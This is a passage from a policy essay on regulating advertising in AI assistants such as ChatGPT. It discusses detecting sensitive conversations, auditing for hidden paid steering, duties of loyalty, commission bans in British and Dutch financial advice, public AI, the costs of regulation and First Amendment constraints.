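According to congress.wiki, the bill's duties apply when a company knows that a user is under 18. A provider could therefore reduce its duties by knowing less about its users' ages. The DSA's "reasonable certainty" standard has a similar weakness, since the act doesn't oblige platforms to collect more data to find out who is a minor. The alternative, checking everyone's age, means collecting more personal information from adults.

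OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as their stated age, the account's age, when they use it and what they talk about. According to its help page, ads for mature content go only to eligible logged-in users, and ads for logged-out users are "appropriate for all audiences". This is a sensible precaution, and it suggests OpenAI expects some logged-out users who see ads to be children.

Utah has gone further than Congress, but only for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, its law has prohibited suppliers from using what a person writes to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. Suppliers must also clearly label any ad in the conversation and disclose who sponsored it. The law therefore covers separate ads and paid wording, but not preferences the chatbot acquired in training.

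The law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. Many people tell ChatGPT what they might tell a therapist, but OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a general-purpose product. A teenager might therefore be better protected when using a small therapy app than when using the assistant they talk to every day.

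Laws on AI-made advertisements have a different purpose. Pennsylvania's October 2026 law requires advertisers to label misleading synthetic content wherever it appears, but it exempts text-only content and doesn't regulate what an assistant recommends (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*).

### How to recognise a sensitive conversation

Utah regulates a type of product, which avoids the difficult problem of deciding which conversations are sensitive. A rule about sensitive conversations would require someone to make that decision, because a user may ask a general assistant about a spreadsheet, a holiday and suicidal thoughts within an hour.

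Keywords aren't enough to identify a sensitive conversation. A medical student may ask about depression for an exam, while a person in despair may ask only how to find a new home for their dog. Checking only the latest message isn't enough either. If someone who has spent a week asking about cots and prams writes that they have lost the baby, the software might recognise the grief but miss it an hour later, when the same person asks how to return a pram.

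The provider's software therefore has to estimate the probability *p* that a conversation is sensitive, and the provider has to choose how much risk to accept. If *r* is the revenue from an ad and *H* is the harm from showing it in a sensitive conversation, the ad is worth showing only if

*r* > *p* × *H*

Suppose an ad earns 1 cent and showing it in a sensitive conversation does $5 of harm. The provider should then withhold the ad whenever the probability that the conversation is sensitive is above 0.2%. This would remove ads from many ordinary conversations, but each mistake costs only a cent. A provider that bears just 10 cents of the harm, through complaints and bad publicity, would keep showing ads until the probability reached 10%. A fine for each sensitive conversation with an ad could make up the difference.

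A legislature could instead list the conversations where ads are allowed, such as those about shopping for clothes or planning a trip. Anything the software couldn't classify would then be free of ads. This rule would be imperfect too, because the software could still show ads to the person returning the pram, whose request looks like shopping.

An assistant already reads a conversation to answer it, so checking whether the conversation is sensitive need not expose anything new. But if the provider records "bereavement" beside a user's name in order to withhold ads, it could later use the same record to target them. A rule on placement should therefore come with a ban on using the classification for anything else, which would also close the gap that Markey identified.

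### Whether outsiders can check a ban on paid answers

Outsiders can check rules on placement fairly well because ads are visible. An auditor can hold a thousand conversations about grief and count how many contain an ad. Outsiders can also check some data practices. Researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, examined nine chatbots and found that six sent chat titles or chat links to outside trackers. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active, according to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The researchers could observe this from a user's side of the connection, but they cannot see what a provider does with conversations on its own computers.

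A ban on paid answers is much harder to check, because outsiders can't show that a company paid, even by comparing answers over time. They have also had to guess when the company began advertising.

The DSA's archive should solve that last problem. It must show each ad, the advertiser, when the ad ran and how many people it reached, and keep that record for a year after the ad last appeared. From January, an auditor could take each ad's start date from the archive and check whether ChatGPT's recommendations changed soon afterwards. But a company that paid for a mention in the answers and never bought a separate ad might not be in the archive.

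Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will also be able to ask OpenAI for internal data to study systemic risks, while other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request about how ChatGPT ranks products, but they would have to show that the ranking concerns a systemic risk.

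The DSA lists effects on consumer protection among those risks, so large-scale hidden steering could well qualify. The Commission also has stronger powers than researchers. It can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms and order access to its databases. It could therefore look for the payment in contracts and accounts, and for the payment's effect in system prompts and training data.

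American regulators can also demand documents, but usually only once they have a reason to investigate. The DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year, whether or not anyone has complained. Routine audits matter most for paid steering, because users who are steered are unlikely to complain. An audit that checked only the labels on ads would still miss the steering.

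## Duties of loyalty, bans on commission and collective control

Duties of loyalty, bans on commission and collective control are meant to remove a provider's reason to slant its answers, whereas audits and fines are meant to catch a provider that has such a reason.

### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, is legally required to act for another person's benefit. Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data in a similar way in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), as a way to protect privacy without violating the US Constitution's First Amendment guarantee of free speech. Laws that restrict what companies do with true information can conflict with that guarantee, but few people think a doctor has a constitutional right to sell patients' secrets.

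In a 2020 essay (abstract in the law blog post *Fiduciaries*, 2020), Balkin argued that digital companies should owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty because users depend on them. These companies use people's data to predict and control what they do, and sell others access to those users. Balkin had companies like Facebook and Google in mind, but his theory fits AI assistants better, because people tell an assistant about their debts or their marriage to get its help and seldom ask Facebook for advice.

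Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, wrote the best-known critique of the information fiduciary model, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its business depended on watching them and selling ads. Directors also have duties to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Khan and Pozen thought the model would cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by weakening directors' duties to shareholders, fiduciary law, or both. They also feared that it would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

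The proposal still attracted bipartisan support in the United States, and by the end of 2020 legislators were considering versions of it in privacy bills, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020). Its defenders have mostly argued for a new statute modelled on fiduciary law. A post on the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy says that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally", because the aim was to borrow and adapt concepts from fiduciary law. LPE Project's *Privacy legislation, not common law duties* notes that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and argues that the idea's value is as a framework for legislation. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) similarly proposes a duty aimed at companies that exploit people who trust them with their data.

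A statute imposing a duty of loyalty to users would largely resolve the conflict with directors' duties to shareholders, since directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable. The conflict with the business model is harder to resolve and depends on how much the duty covers. A provider could sell labelled ads below its answers and still be loyal to users in the content of those answers. Loyalty in everything the provider does, including how long it keeps people talking and how it uses their chats, would be much harder.

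### What a loyal assistant would do

Suppose the parents of a newborn ask an assistant to compare two washing machines. The sponsored one costs $900 and is very quiet. The unsponsored one costs $650, is louder, and is just as reliable. A duty of loyalty would require the assistant to:

1. recommend the sponsored machine only if it would have done so without the payment;
2. ask about whatever matters most to the parents, such as their budget and whether the machine will stand next to the baby's room, rather than only about noise;
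3. mention the $250 difference in price and any serious fault in either machine;
4. ignore the payment even if the two machines seem equally good;
5. use what the parents said about the baby to help them choose, not to sell them something else later.

Loyalty doesn't mean always choosing the cheapest product. If the baby wakes at every sound, the $900 machine may well be the right advice.

Fiduciary law is traditionally stricter than this. A trustee generally can't keep a secret profit from the role, even if the beneficiary lost nothing by it. Under such a rule, the provider couldn't take a commission on the $900 machine even if it were the best choice. The strict version is also easier to enforce, because an authority would have to find the payment but not work out what the assistant would have said without it.

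Clients can usually waive the rule by giving informed consent. If providers of assistants could obtain that consent through their terms of service, the duty would protect very few people. Only about half of users notice a "Sponsored" link, so a box ticked at sign-up is poor evidence that a user understood the conflict.

A legislature would also have to decide how the duty applies to separate ads. Read strictly, the duty might forbid an ad for a worse washing machine below an honest answer. The legislature could avoid this by applying the duty to answers and to the use of conversations, and leaving separate ads to the rules on labelling and placement.

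### Why commissions bias advice

Among the markets in which governments have tried these remedies, financial advice is the closest to AI assistants that carry advertising. Clients often can't judge the advice even years later, because a good investment may do badly through bad luck. Sellers of investments and mortgages have also long paid advisers commission.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, use a simple model of an adviser who recommends either product A or product B. Each product suits some clients. After talking to a client, the adviser thinks that A is the better match with probability *q*. The two products pay commissions of *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ, and recommending the wrong one costs the adviser ρ, through legal liability, damage to reputation or a bad conscience. The adviser can therefore expect:

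from recommending A: *f*ₐ − (1 − *q*) × ρ

from recommending B: *f*ᵦ − *q* × ρ

Setting these equal gives the probability above which the adviser recommends A:

*q*\* = 1/2 − (*f*ₐ − *f*ᵦ) ÷ 2ρ

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends product A if it has more than a 50% chance of being the better match, so the client gets whichever product is more likely to suit. If A pays $20 more and a bad match costs the adviser $100, this threshold falls to 40%. It falls to 25% if a bad match costs $40, and at $20 the adviser recommends A to everyone. A provider whose users rarely discover a bad recommendation is in much the same position as an adviser who loses little from a bad match (a low ρ). Liability would raise ρ, and a ban on commission would remove the difference between the two commissions, *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ.

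Whether a ban helps depends largely on what clients believe. Wary clients know that commissions influence advice and allow for this when they value a recommendation. If they can see that a commission is large, they will pay less for the product, so its seller has a reason to keep the commission down. Naive clients think the threshold is always 50%.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, show why naive clients tend to get advice for free. Suppose a client expects to buy a premium product half the time, but the adviser will recommend it 70% of the time. The adviser cuts the fee for advice by $10, and the seller raises the product's price by $20. The client thinks this makes no difference, since half of $20 is $10. But the average client pays 70% of $20, or $14, so the two firms together gain $4. They can repeat this until the fee reaches zero. An honest rival that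 charges a fee will look more expensive, so competition doesn't solve the problem.

Many clients seem naive. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investments in Europe, in which more than half thought that advisers or sellers' own staff gave completely independent information. Users of a free assistant could easily make the same mistake if it began taking commission.

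A ban on commissions can also make advice worse. An adviser on a flat fee has little reason to find out whether an unusual product suits a client, while a commission rewards the effort. If clients are wary enough to allow for the bias, they may get better advice with commissions than without them. I think this argument is weaker for AI assistants, because a model can read the specifications of fifty washing machines in seconds, but payments from sellers might still fund more accurate product data.

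Limits on commission can also favour companies that sell their own products, since they don't need to pay an outsider to recommend those products. Google, for example, could steer travellers to its own travel services without taking a commission from anyone. A ban on paid steering would therefore need a separate rule on self-preference.

### What happened in Britain

At the end of 2012, Britain banned investment advisers from taking commission from product providers, as part of reforms called the Retail Distribution Review. Clients then had to pay for advice themselves. The reforms also raised the qualifications required of advisers and tightened the rules on disclosing charges, so the effect of the ban is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

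Product bias fell after the ban. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, commissioned outside consultants to review the first two years. According to the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), sales of products that had paid high commissions declined, while sales of those that had paid little or none increased. The shift came so close to the start of the ban that other changes in the market couldn't fully explain it. Product prices fell by at least as much as the old commissions. But the price of advice rose for at least some clients, and the consultants couldn't tell whether people paid less overall.

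Most firms also charged clients fees that depended on a sale. An adviser paid a fee only when the client invests no longer has a reason to prefer one fund over another, but still has a reason not to suggest paying off the mortgage instead. Any ban on commission for assistants would have to deal with the same problem. If a company earned the same flat commission on every washing machine its assistant sold, it would have no reason to promote one model over another, but it would still gain if the assistant told people to replace machines they could repair.

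Critics had expected the ban to create an advice gap, leaving people who couldn't or wouldn't pay a fee without advice. The 2014 review found little evidence that advice had become much less available, and most advisers could still take on clients. But some people decided that advice wasn't worth the money once they saw what it cost.

The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. But the average client had more than £150,000 under advice, and 54% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support. Advisers charged an average of 2.4% for initial advice, and firms estimated that taking on a new client cost around £1,000. A 2.4% charge would bring in £600 from a client with £25,000 and £6,000 from one with £250,000, which helps explain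 why firms preferred wealthier clients.

The ban removed one reason for bad advice, but advice was still a credence good, and clients still weren't good judges of what they were paying for. More than 80% of ongoing services charged one of three round percentages, and those that charged 1% a year were not noticeably different from those that charged 0.5%. Many clients didn't know what they paid.

### The Dutch ban

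The Netherlands banned commission on mortgages and life insurance from the start of 2013. DutchNews.nl's *Ban on commission to be extended to asset and investment advice* (2013) reports the finance minister's plan to go further. In 2014 the country extended the ban to investment firms, including those that only carry out customers' orders, as the law firm De Brauw's *New ban on inducements for investment firms* explains.

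The Dutch rules also cover companies that sell their own products. Gorter (2012), in *Commission Bans and the Source and Quality of Financial Advice*, a paper for the Dutch central bank, extended Inderst and Ottaviani's model to a market where clients can get advice from either an intermediary or the seller. Under the Dutch regulator's guidance, a bank or insurer that sells directly must work out what its advice and distribution cost, from first contact to signature (AFM), which makes it harder to present its own advice as free.

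Structured products are complex investments that often carry high fees. According to Structured Retail Products' *Looking back*, the number issued to Dutch retail investors fell from 170 in 2010 to 25 in 2021. But the steepest fall came before the ban, as companies prepared for it, and the trade publication attributes the decline more to transparency and standardisation than to the ban.

Lobby groups draw opposite conclusions from the two countries. *The case for banning commissions* (2019), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that commissions lead advisers to recommend whatever pays them most. *Effects of inducement bans* (2023), from the German fund industry association BVI, used quarterly data from 1999 to 2023 and found that households put less new money into funds after both bans. BVI suggests an advice gap as one possible cause, though it calls the test tentative. Its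 members also have an interest in keeping commissions, and other causes are hard to rule out with only two countries. Even if the fall is real, it is unclear how much of it harmed savers, since some of the money might have gone into funds that suited the adviser better than the client.

### American evidence on loyalty

Sales of annuities in the United States provide evidence on the duty of loyalty itself. An annuity is a contract in which someone pays an insurer now, usually for an income in retirement, and choosing one is complicated enough that many buyers depend on a broker.

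In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling the expensive ones, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell 52%, and sales became more sensitive to expenses.

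Companies evidently changed what they sold in response to a proposed rule, before a court had punished anyone. But a comparison of sales before and after one event can also reflect other changes in the market. The rule never took full effect, because an appeals court struck it down in 2018.

Some American states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers through court decisions, and others don't. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference and records of individual sales of deferred annuities to estimate the duty's effects. They found that it raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $250 a year on $100,000, and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

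Fewer firms could be a good or a bad sign. If the duty only added paperwork, it would drive out small honest firms along with the rest. If it made bad advice more expensive to give, it would mainly discourage firms that relied on giving it. Bhattacharya and colleagues separated the two effects with a model of the market and found that both mattered. In their simulations, making the duty stricter continued to improve the advice, although the simulations went beyond the differences they could observe between states.

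### How far the comparison holds

When Britain banned commissions, advisers could charge fees instead because their clients had money to invest, and the fee could come out of it. Many people who use an assistant pay nothing and have no such money from which to take a fee. A ban on all advertising would therefore threaten the free service in a way that the British ban did not threaten advice for the wealthy.

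A ban limited to payments for influence over answers would be much cheaper. If OpenAI sells only ads that are separate from its answers, as it says, the ban would cost it nothing today, though it would prevent the company from selling recommendations later.

A ban on commission should depend on what a payment buys rather than how the parties calculate it, so the term "commission" isn't precise enough. ChatGPT's advertisers can already bid for sales, which means OpenAI may earn money when a user buys a product shown in a separate ad. That looks like commission, but the ad doesn't change the answer. If a hotel chain paid a monthly fee for the assistant to describe its hotels more favourably, the payment would look less like commission but do more harm.

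Assistants are easier to supervise than human advisers. Britain had more than 5,000 advice firms and 27,000 advisers, who gave much of their advice in private meetings. Supervisors and consumer groups have had to send in mystery shoppers, as BEUC describes. An assistant's provider can keep a record of every conversation, so an auditor could compare paid and unpaid answers using real users' questions instead of invented ones. Because these records are private, the auditor should probably work on the provider's computers and take away only the totals.

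Loyalty is harder to define for an assistant, though. Researchers can measure an annuity's fees and returns, so they can say whether the duty helped. It is much less clear which novel or holiday would have been best for someone. People also ask for things that are bad for them, and a loyal assistant might either respect their wishes or protect their health. A legislature could start with subjects where bad advice is costly and measurable, such as loans, insurance and pensions. Many countries already have rules for human advisers on these subjects.

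### A binding board or a trust for users' data

A duty of loyalty leaves the provider in charge and punishes it for disloyalty, but Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher, would take some decisions away from the provider. She worked for two years on how to build and price models and on early safety policies, and resigned the day ChatGPT's ads began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

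In her New York Times essay, also published in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, Hitzig doesn't call ads immoral. She expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles but thought the company would later have strong incentives to override them. She recalls that Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes and then abolished the votes. She proposes three ways to keep assistants widely available without leaving companies free to manipulate their users.

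One alternative to advertising is a cross-subsidy. Businesses that use AI for valuable work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecoms companies already contribute to a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households. The surcharge could be fairly small at first. ChatGPT's ads brought in about $2 billion a year before the holidays, out of roughly $50 billion in total revenue. If businesses supplied half of the other $48 billion, a surcharge of about 8% on what they pay would replace the ad revenue. But a provider that imposed it alone would lose business customers to cheaper rivals, so the scheme would probably need a law covering all providers. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as replacing an employee's.

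Hitzig's second proposal would keep the ads but add a board of independent experts and representatives of the people whose data is at stake. The board would have binding authority over which conversations the company could use for targeting, what counts as a material change of policy and what users are told. Such a board might have delayed or refused OpenAI's April change to where ads may appear.

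Hitzig cites two precedents. German law gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on which posts to remove. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* objects that Meta "routinely ignored and flouted" its board, and Hitzig acknowledges the criticism. The German example is stronger, because a company can't abolish an arrangement that the law requires. Even a board with binding authority would need more powers than Hitzig lists, since control over data and policy doesn't necessarily include the right to inspect system prompts and advertisers' contracts.

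The third proposal would put users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interests. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their encrypted health data and decide case by case whether to share it with researchers. The members govern it through a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

MIDATA's member control would be difficult to copy for an assistant with a billion users, most of whom would never attend an assembly or vote. MIDATA's members also decide on a limited number of research projects, while an assistant may choose an ad many times a day. A trust could instead set general rules, such as no targeting based on past chats. But controlling stored data wouldn't be enough to prevent paid steering, because an assistant can recommend a sponsor's washing machine using only the current question,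 which it has to read to answer.

### Publicly funded assistants

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. These would exist alongside commercial models, as public broadcasters do alongside commercial channels. An assistant built on a public model would have no advertisers and so no commercial reason to prefer one hotel over another. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre took a step in this direction in September 2025 by releasing an open model called Apertus, though a model that anyone can download is still some way from an assistant that most people would want to use.

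A public assistant would have difficulty keeping up with commercial providers, which spend enormous sums on better models. If its answers were noticeably worse, few people would choose it, and it would protect only those who did. But it might not need the best model to compare washing machines, and a public body could build on an open-weight model instead of training its own.

Public funding also creates a conflict of interest. A government that pays for an assistant may want to influence what the assistant says about taxes, protests or elections, and users would find political steering as hard to notice as commercial steering. Independent trustees and funding fixed for several years could reduce the pressure, as they do for some broadcasters, but a hostile government could still replace the trustees or cut the money. The case for a public assistant is therefore much stronger for shopping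 advice than for political information. Even people who never used it could benefit, because journalists and auditors could compare its recommendations with those of commercial assistants and investigate any differences.

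## What regulation costs and how it can fail

If neither advertisers nor taxpayers pay for an assistant, its users have to, and some of them can't afford it. In *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that advertising moves the cost of AI from consumers to businesses. If lawmakers discourage or forbid ads, it expects paywalls to become "higher, tighter, and a lot more expensive", which would hurt people with little money the most. OpenAI similarly says that ads support ChatGPT's free plan and so help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

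### What ads pay for today

Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February, and that ChatGPT's free plan allowed 10 messages every five hours before OpenAI moved the user to a weaker model. Without ads, OpenAI would probably tighten those limits before it closed the free plan. Free users who turn ads off already get fewer messages.

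ChatGPT's ads bring in about $2.50 per user a year, even at the holiday peak. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the price of the Go plan at $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year, and about $4.40 a month in India. The gap between ad revenue and the subscription price supports R Street's argument, because ads can bring in $2.50 a year from someone who would never pay $96.

But $2.50 doesn't cover the cost of a free user. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) infers from press reports that OpenAI spent around $4 billion on serving free users in 2025. TechSpot puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and its subscribers at about 50 million. That leaves roughly 850 million free users, at a cost of $4.70 each. The cost per free user in 2025 was probably higher, because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of that year. At $4.70, ads would cover about half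 the cost of a free user at the holiday peak and just over a third before it.

OpenAI also ran the free plan for more than three years without ads, using subscriptions and investors' money. Its operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Losing $2 billion of ad revenue would increase a loss of that size by about a tenth. To replace that revenue, OpenAI would need about 21 million more Go subscribers, fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users. A ban on all ads would therefore be unlikely to end free ChatGPT next year, but it could still matter to investors, who accept losses now because they expect revenue later.

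The access argument also leaves out the quality of the advice poorer users get. One subscriber interviewed by Michigan Public worries that AI companies could skew their models towards advertisers, so she researches products on Kagi, a paid search engine without ads. Someone who can't afford a subscription doesn't have that option, and would get worse advice if free assistants sold recommendations.

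### How much a ban could cost later

The sum could become much larger. OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue for 2030, and The Decoder reports that it is aiming for 2.75 billion weekly users by then. That would be about $36 per user a year. OpenAI may fall far short of these targets, but even half that amount would be seven times today's figure. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in January that ads could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users.

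Free users may also come to depend on ads for access to more than a chatbot. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that OpenAI would probably always offer a free version of the current product, but he didn't promise a free version of its successor, an assistant that acts on its own and costs more to run. Ads might pay for free access to that assistant, but they fit it poorly because people have less reason to look at a screen while it works in the background.

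Higher ad revenue would make a total ban more expensive for free users, but it would also give providers more reason to slant answers. Banning only paid steering would address the slanting while leaving separate ads in place. Suppose that in 2030 a provider could earn $30 per user from separate ads and another $6 by selling recommendations. Banning all advertising would cost the provider $36 per user, compared with $6 for banning only paid steering.

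R Street defends "the option to choose ad-supported services", which is a good defence of labelled ads but not of hidden steering, which no user chose. Openly paid recommendations are a harder case. Some people might knowingly accept them in return for more messages, and a ban would take that option away. But the bookshop experiments give some reason to doubt that a label would make this an informed choice.

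Limits on targeting fall between the two kinds of ban, because they allow ads but can make them less valuable. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, another American think tank, recommends mandatory disclosure of paid content but opposes a ban on targeted advertising. Europe's privacy laws provide the best evidence on what such limits cost.

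### What earlier rules did

Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, studied a European directive that made it harder to track people across websites. Five countries put it into law between December 2003 and June 2004. The data covered 9,596 banner campaigns over eight years and 3.3 million survey responses. In each campaign, a research firm randomly showed the ad to half the people it surveyed, then asked everyone whether they were likely to buy the product. The effect of the law is then:

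lift = share of viewers likely to buy − share of non-viewers likely to buy

effect of the law = change in lift in Europe − change in lift elsewhere

If the lift fell from 3 percentage points to 1 in Europe and stayed at 3 elsewhere, the law would have reduced it by 2 points, or about two-thirds. The actual fall was around 65%. The law, rather than Europeans growing tired of banners, was probably the cause, because the ads worked as well as before when Europeans visited foreign sites, and worse when foreigners visited European ones.

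The 65% figure is probably too high for an assistant. News sites lost the most, while travel and parenting sites lost far less, because someone reading about prams has already revealed an interest in them. Someone chatting about prams has too. A rule against targeting by past chats would therefore leave the provider with its best information, as long as it could still use the current chat. Even if revenue fell by 65%, the loss today would be about $1.60 per user a year.

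The study also measured what people said they would buy. A drop in that measure is a cost to advertisers but not necessarily to anyone else, since some people who decide not to buy may have avoided a bad purchase.

Getting consent can also be expensive. Executives at two large European companies told Goldfarb and Tucker that getting explicit consent to tracking cost around €15 per user in administration and incentives. For an AI assistant, that would equal several years of ad revenue per user. But an assistant with user accounts can ask for consent on screen at almost no cost.

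Privacy rules may also help the largest companies. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. They visited each site as if from France and recorded its vendors, the outside companies that supply services such as ads and visitor statistics. The table shows changes from pre-GDPR levels.

| Measure | One week after | End of 2018 |
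|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, chiefly those owned by Google and Facebook, and drop smaller ones. The study didn't measure prices, so it doesn't show whether the remaining vendors used their stronger position to charge more. The later figures are also less certain, because vendor use had been growing for years and might have recovered anyway.

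The fall in vendor use had a benefit as well as a drawback. Sites that dropped vendors shared their visitors' data with fewer companies, which was one of the law's aims.

For assistants, the finding applies best to rules on data sharing. OpenAI works with more than 50 technology and measurement partners. If a law made each partnership risky, OpenAI might keep only the largest partners or do the work itself. A ban on paid steering wouldn't restrict data sharing, so it wouldn't have this effect.

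*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most worrying estimate. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, it found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. By their model of the market, consumers lost about a third of the long-run benefit they got from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

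A law like the GDPR could deter small companies from building assistants, or the shopping tools that assistants use. But the GDPR imposes many duties on anyone who handles personal data, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a single ban on selling recommendations would do. A small developer that has never sold recommendations wouldn't have to change anything.

Restricting advertising can protect established brands. Johnson and colleagues cite older studies in which such restrictions made the cigarette and alcohol markets more concentrated. A ban on all ads in assistants might have the same effect on the market for running shoes, because models tend to suggest established brands and a new company would have no way to appear beside them. R Street reports that 76% of small businesses say losing online advertising would harm their marketing. This is a good reason to allow ads that are separate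 from the answer, but it doesn't justify letting the new company pay for a place in the answer.

### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a rule can also fail in court. The First Amendment protects advertising, but less strongly than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision of 1980, which struck down a ban on promotional advertising by an electric utility, a court asks:

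1. whether the advertising is lawful and not misleading, since other advertising has no protection;
2. whether the government has a substantial interest in restricting it;
3. whether the restriction directly advances that interest;
4. whether the restriction goes further than necessary.

A ban on hidden paid recommendations should survive a court challenge, because hiding the payment makes the recommendation misleading, which settles the case at the first of the four questions. A ban on openly paid recommendations would have to pass all four. The provider would argue that a label is enough, so evidence on whether labels work could decide the case. Labels made little difference in the bookshop experiments, which helps the government, but that result was imprecise, and a court might want better evidence before it allowed a ban.

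Courts are more lenient when a law requires disclosure. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if the requirements are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A "Sponsored" label fits that description. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) finds a strong constitutional basis for state laws that require transparency from AI platforms.

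The First Amendment limits the disclosures that a law can require. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about services they opposed, including abortion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. A rule that made providers publish their entire system prompts might meet the same objection, since prompts can contain instructions on politics and religion. A rule that covered only instructions about sponsors would be legally safer.

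Limits on ad targeting can be challenged under the First Amendment. In *Sorrell* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing while letting others use the same records. A ban on using chats for ads, but not for research or product design, could face the same challenge. A state could answer that people tell an assistant far more about themselves than prescription records reveal about doctors.

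The Court gives the strongest protection to editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Courts have not settled whether this reasoning covers an assistant's answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts do protect such output, a law requiring answers to be neutral or accurate would be hard to defend in court.

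| Rule | Main question for a court | Risk of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on hidden paid recommendations | Does hiding the payment mislead people? | Low |
| "Sponsored" label | Is it factual and easy to provide? | Low |
| Publication of system prompts | Does it force companies to explain their views? | Moderate |
| Ban on openly paid recommendations | Would a label be enough? | Moderate |
| Ban on using chats for ads | Does it single out marketing? | Moderate to high |
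| Ban on all ads | Why forbid truthful, labelled ads? | High |
| Duty to give neutral answers on every subject | Does it override editorial choices? | Very high |

A duty of loyalty is harder to classify under the First Amendment. Balkin based the idea on the rules that bind doctors and lawyers, but in the pregnancy-centre case the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. A duty limited to financial conflicts of interest would probably be easier to defend than a general duty to give good advice.

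### When regulators fail

Regulation can fail for some of the same reasons as the market. The regulator's work is also close to a credence good, because voters can't tell whether a regulator that brought no cases found nothing wrong or never looked, just as users can't tell whether an answer was steered.

Large companies can use regulation to put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. They can hire former officials, write detailed comments on every draft and ask for duties that only they can afford. If a law requires an audit that costs $5 million a year, a company with $2 billion in ad revenue spends 0.25% of that revenue on it, while a rival with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can limit this disadvantage by applying expensive duties only above a certain size, as the Digital Services Act does.

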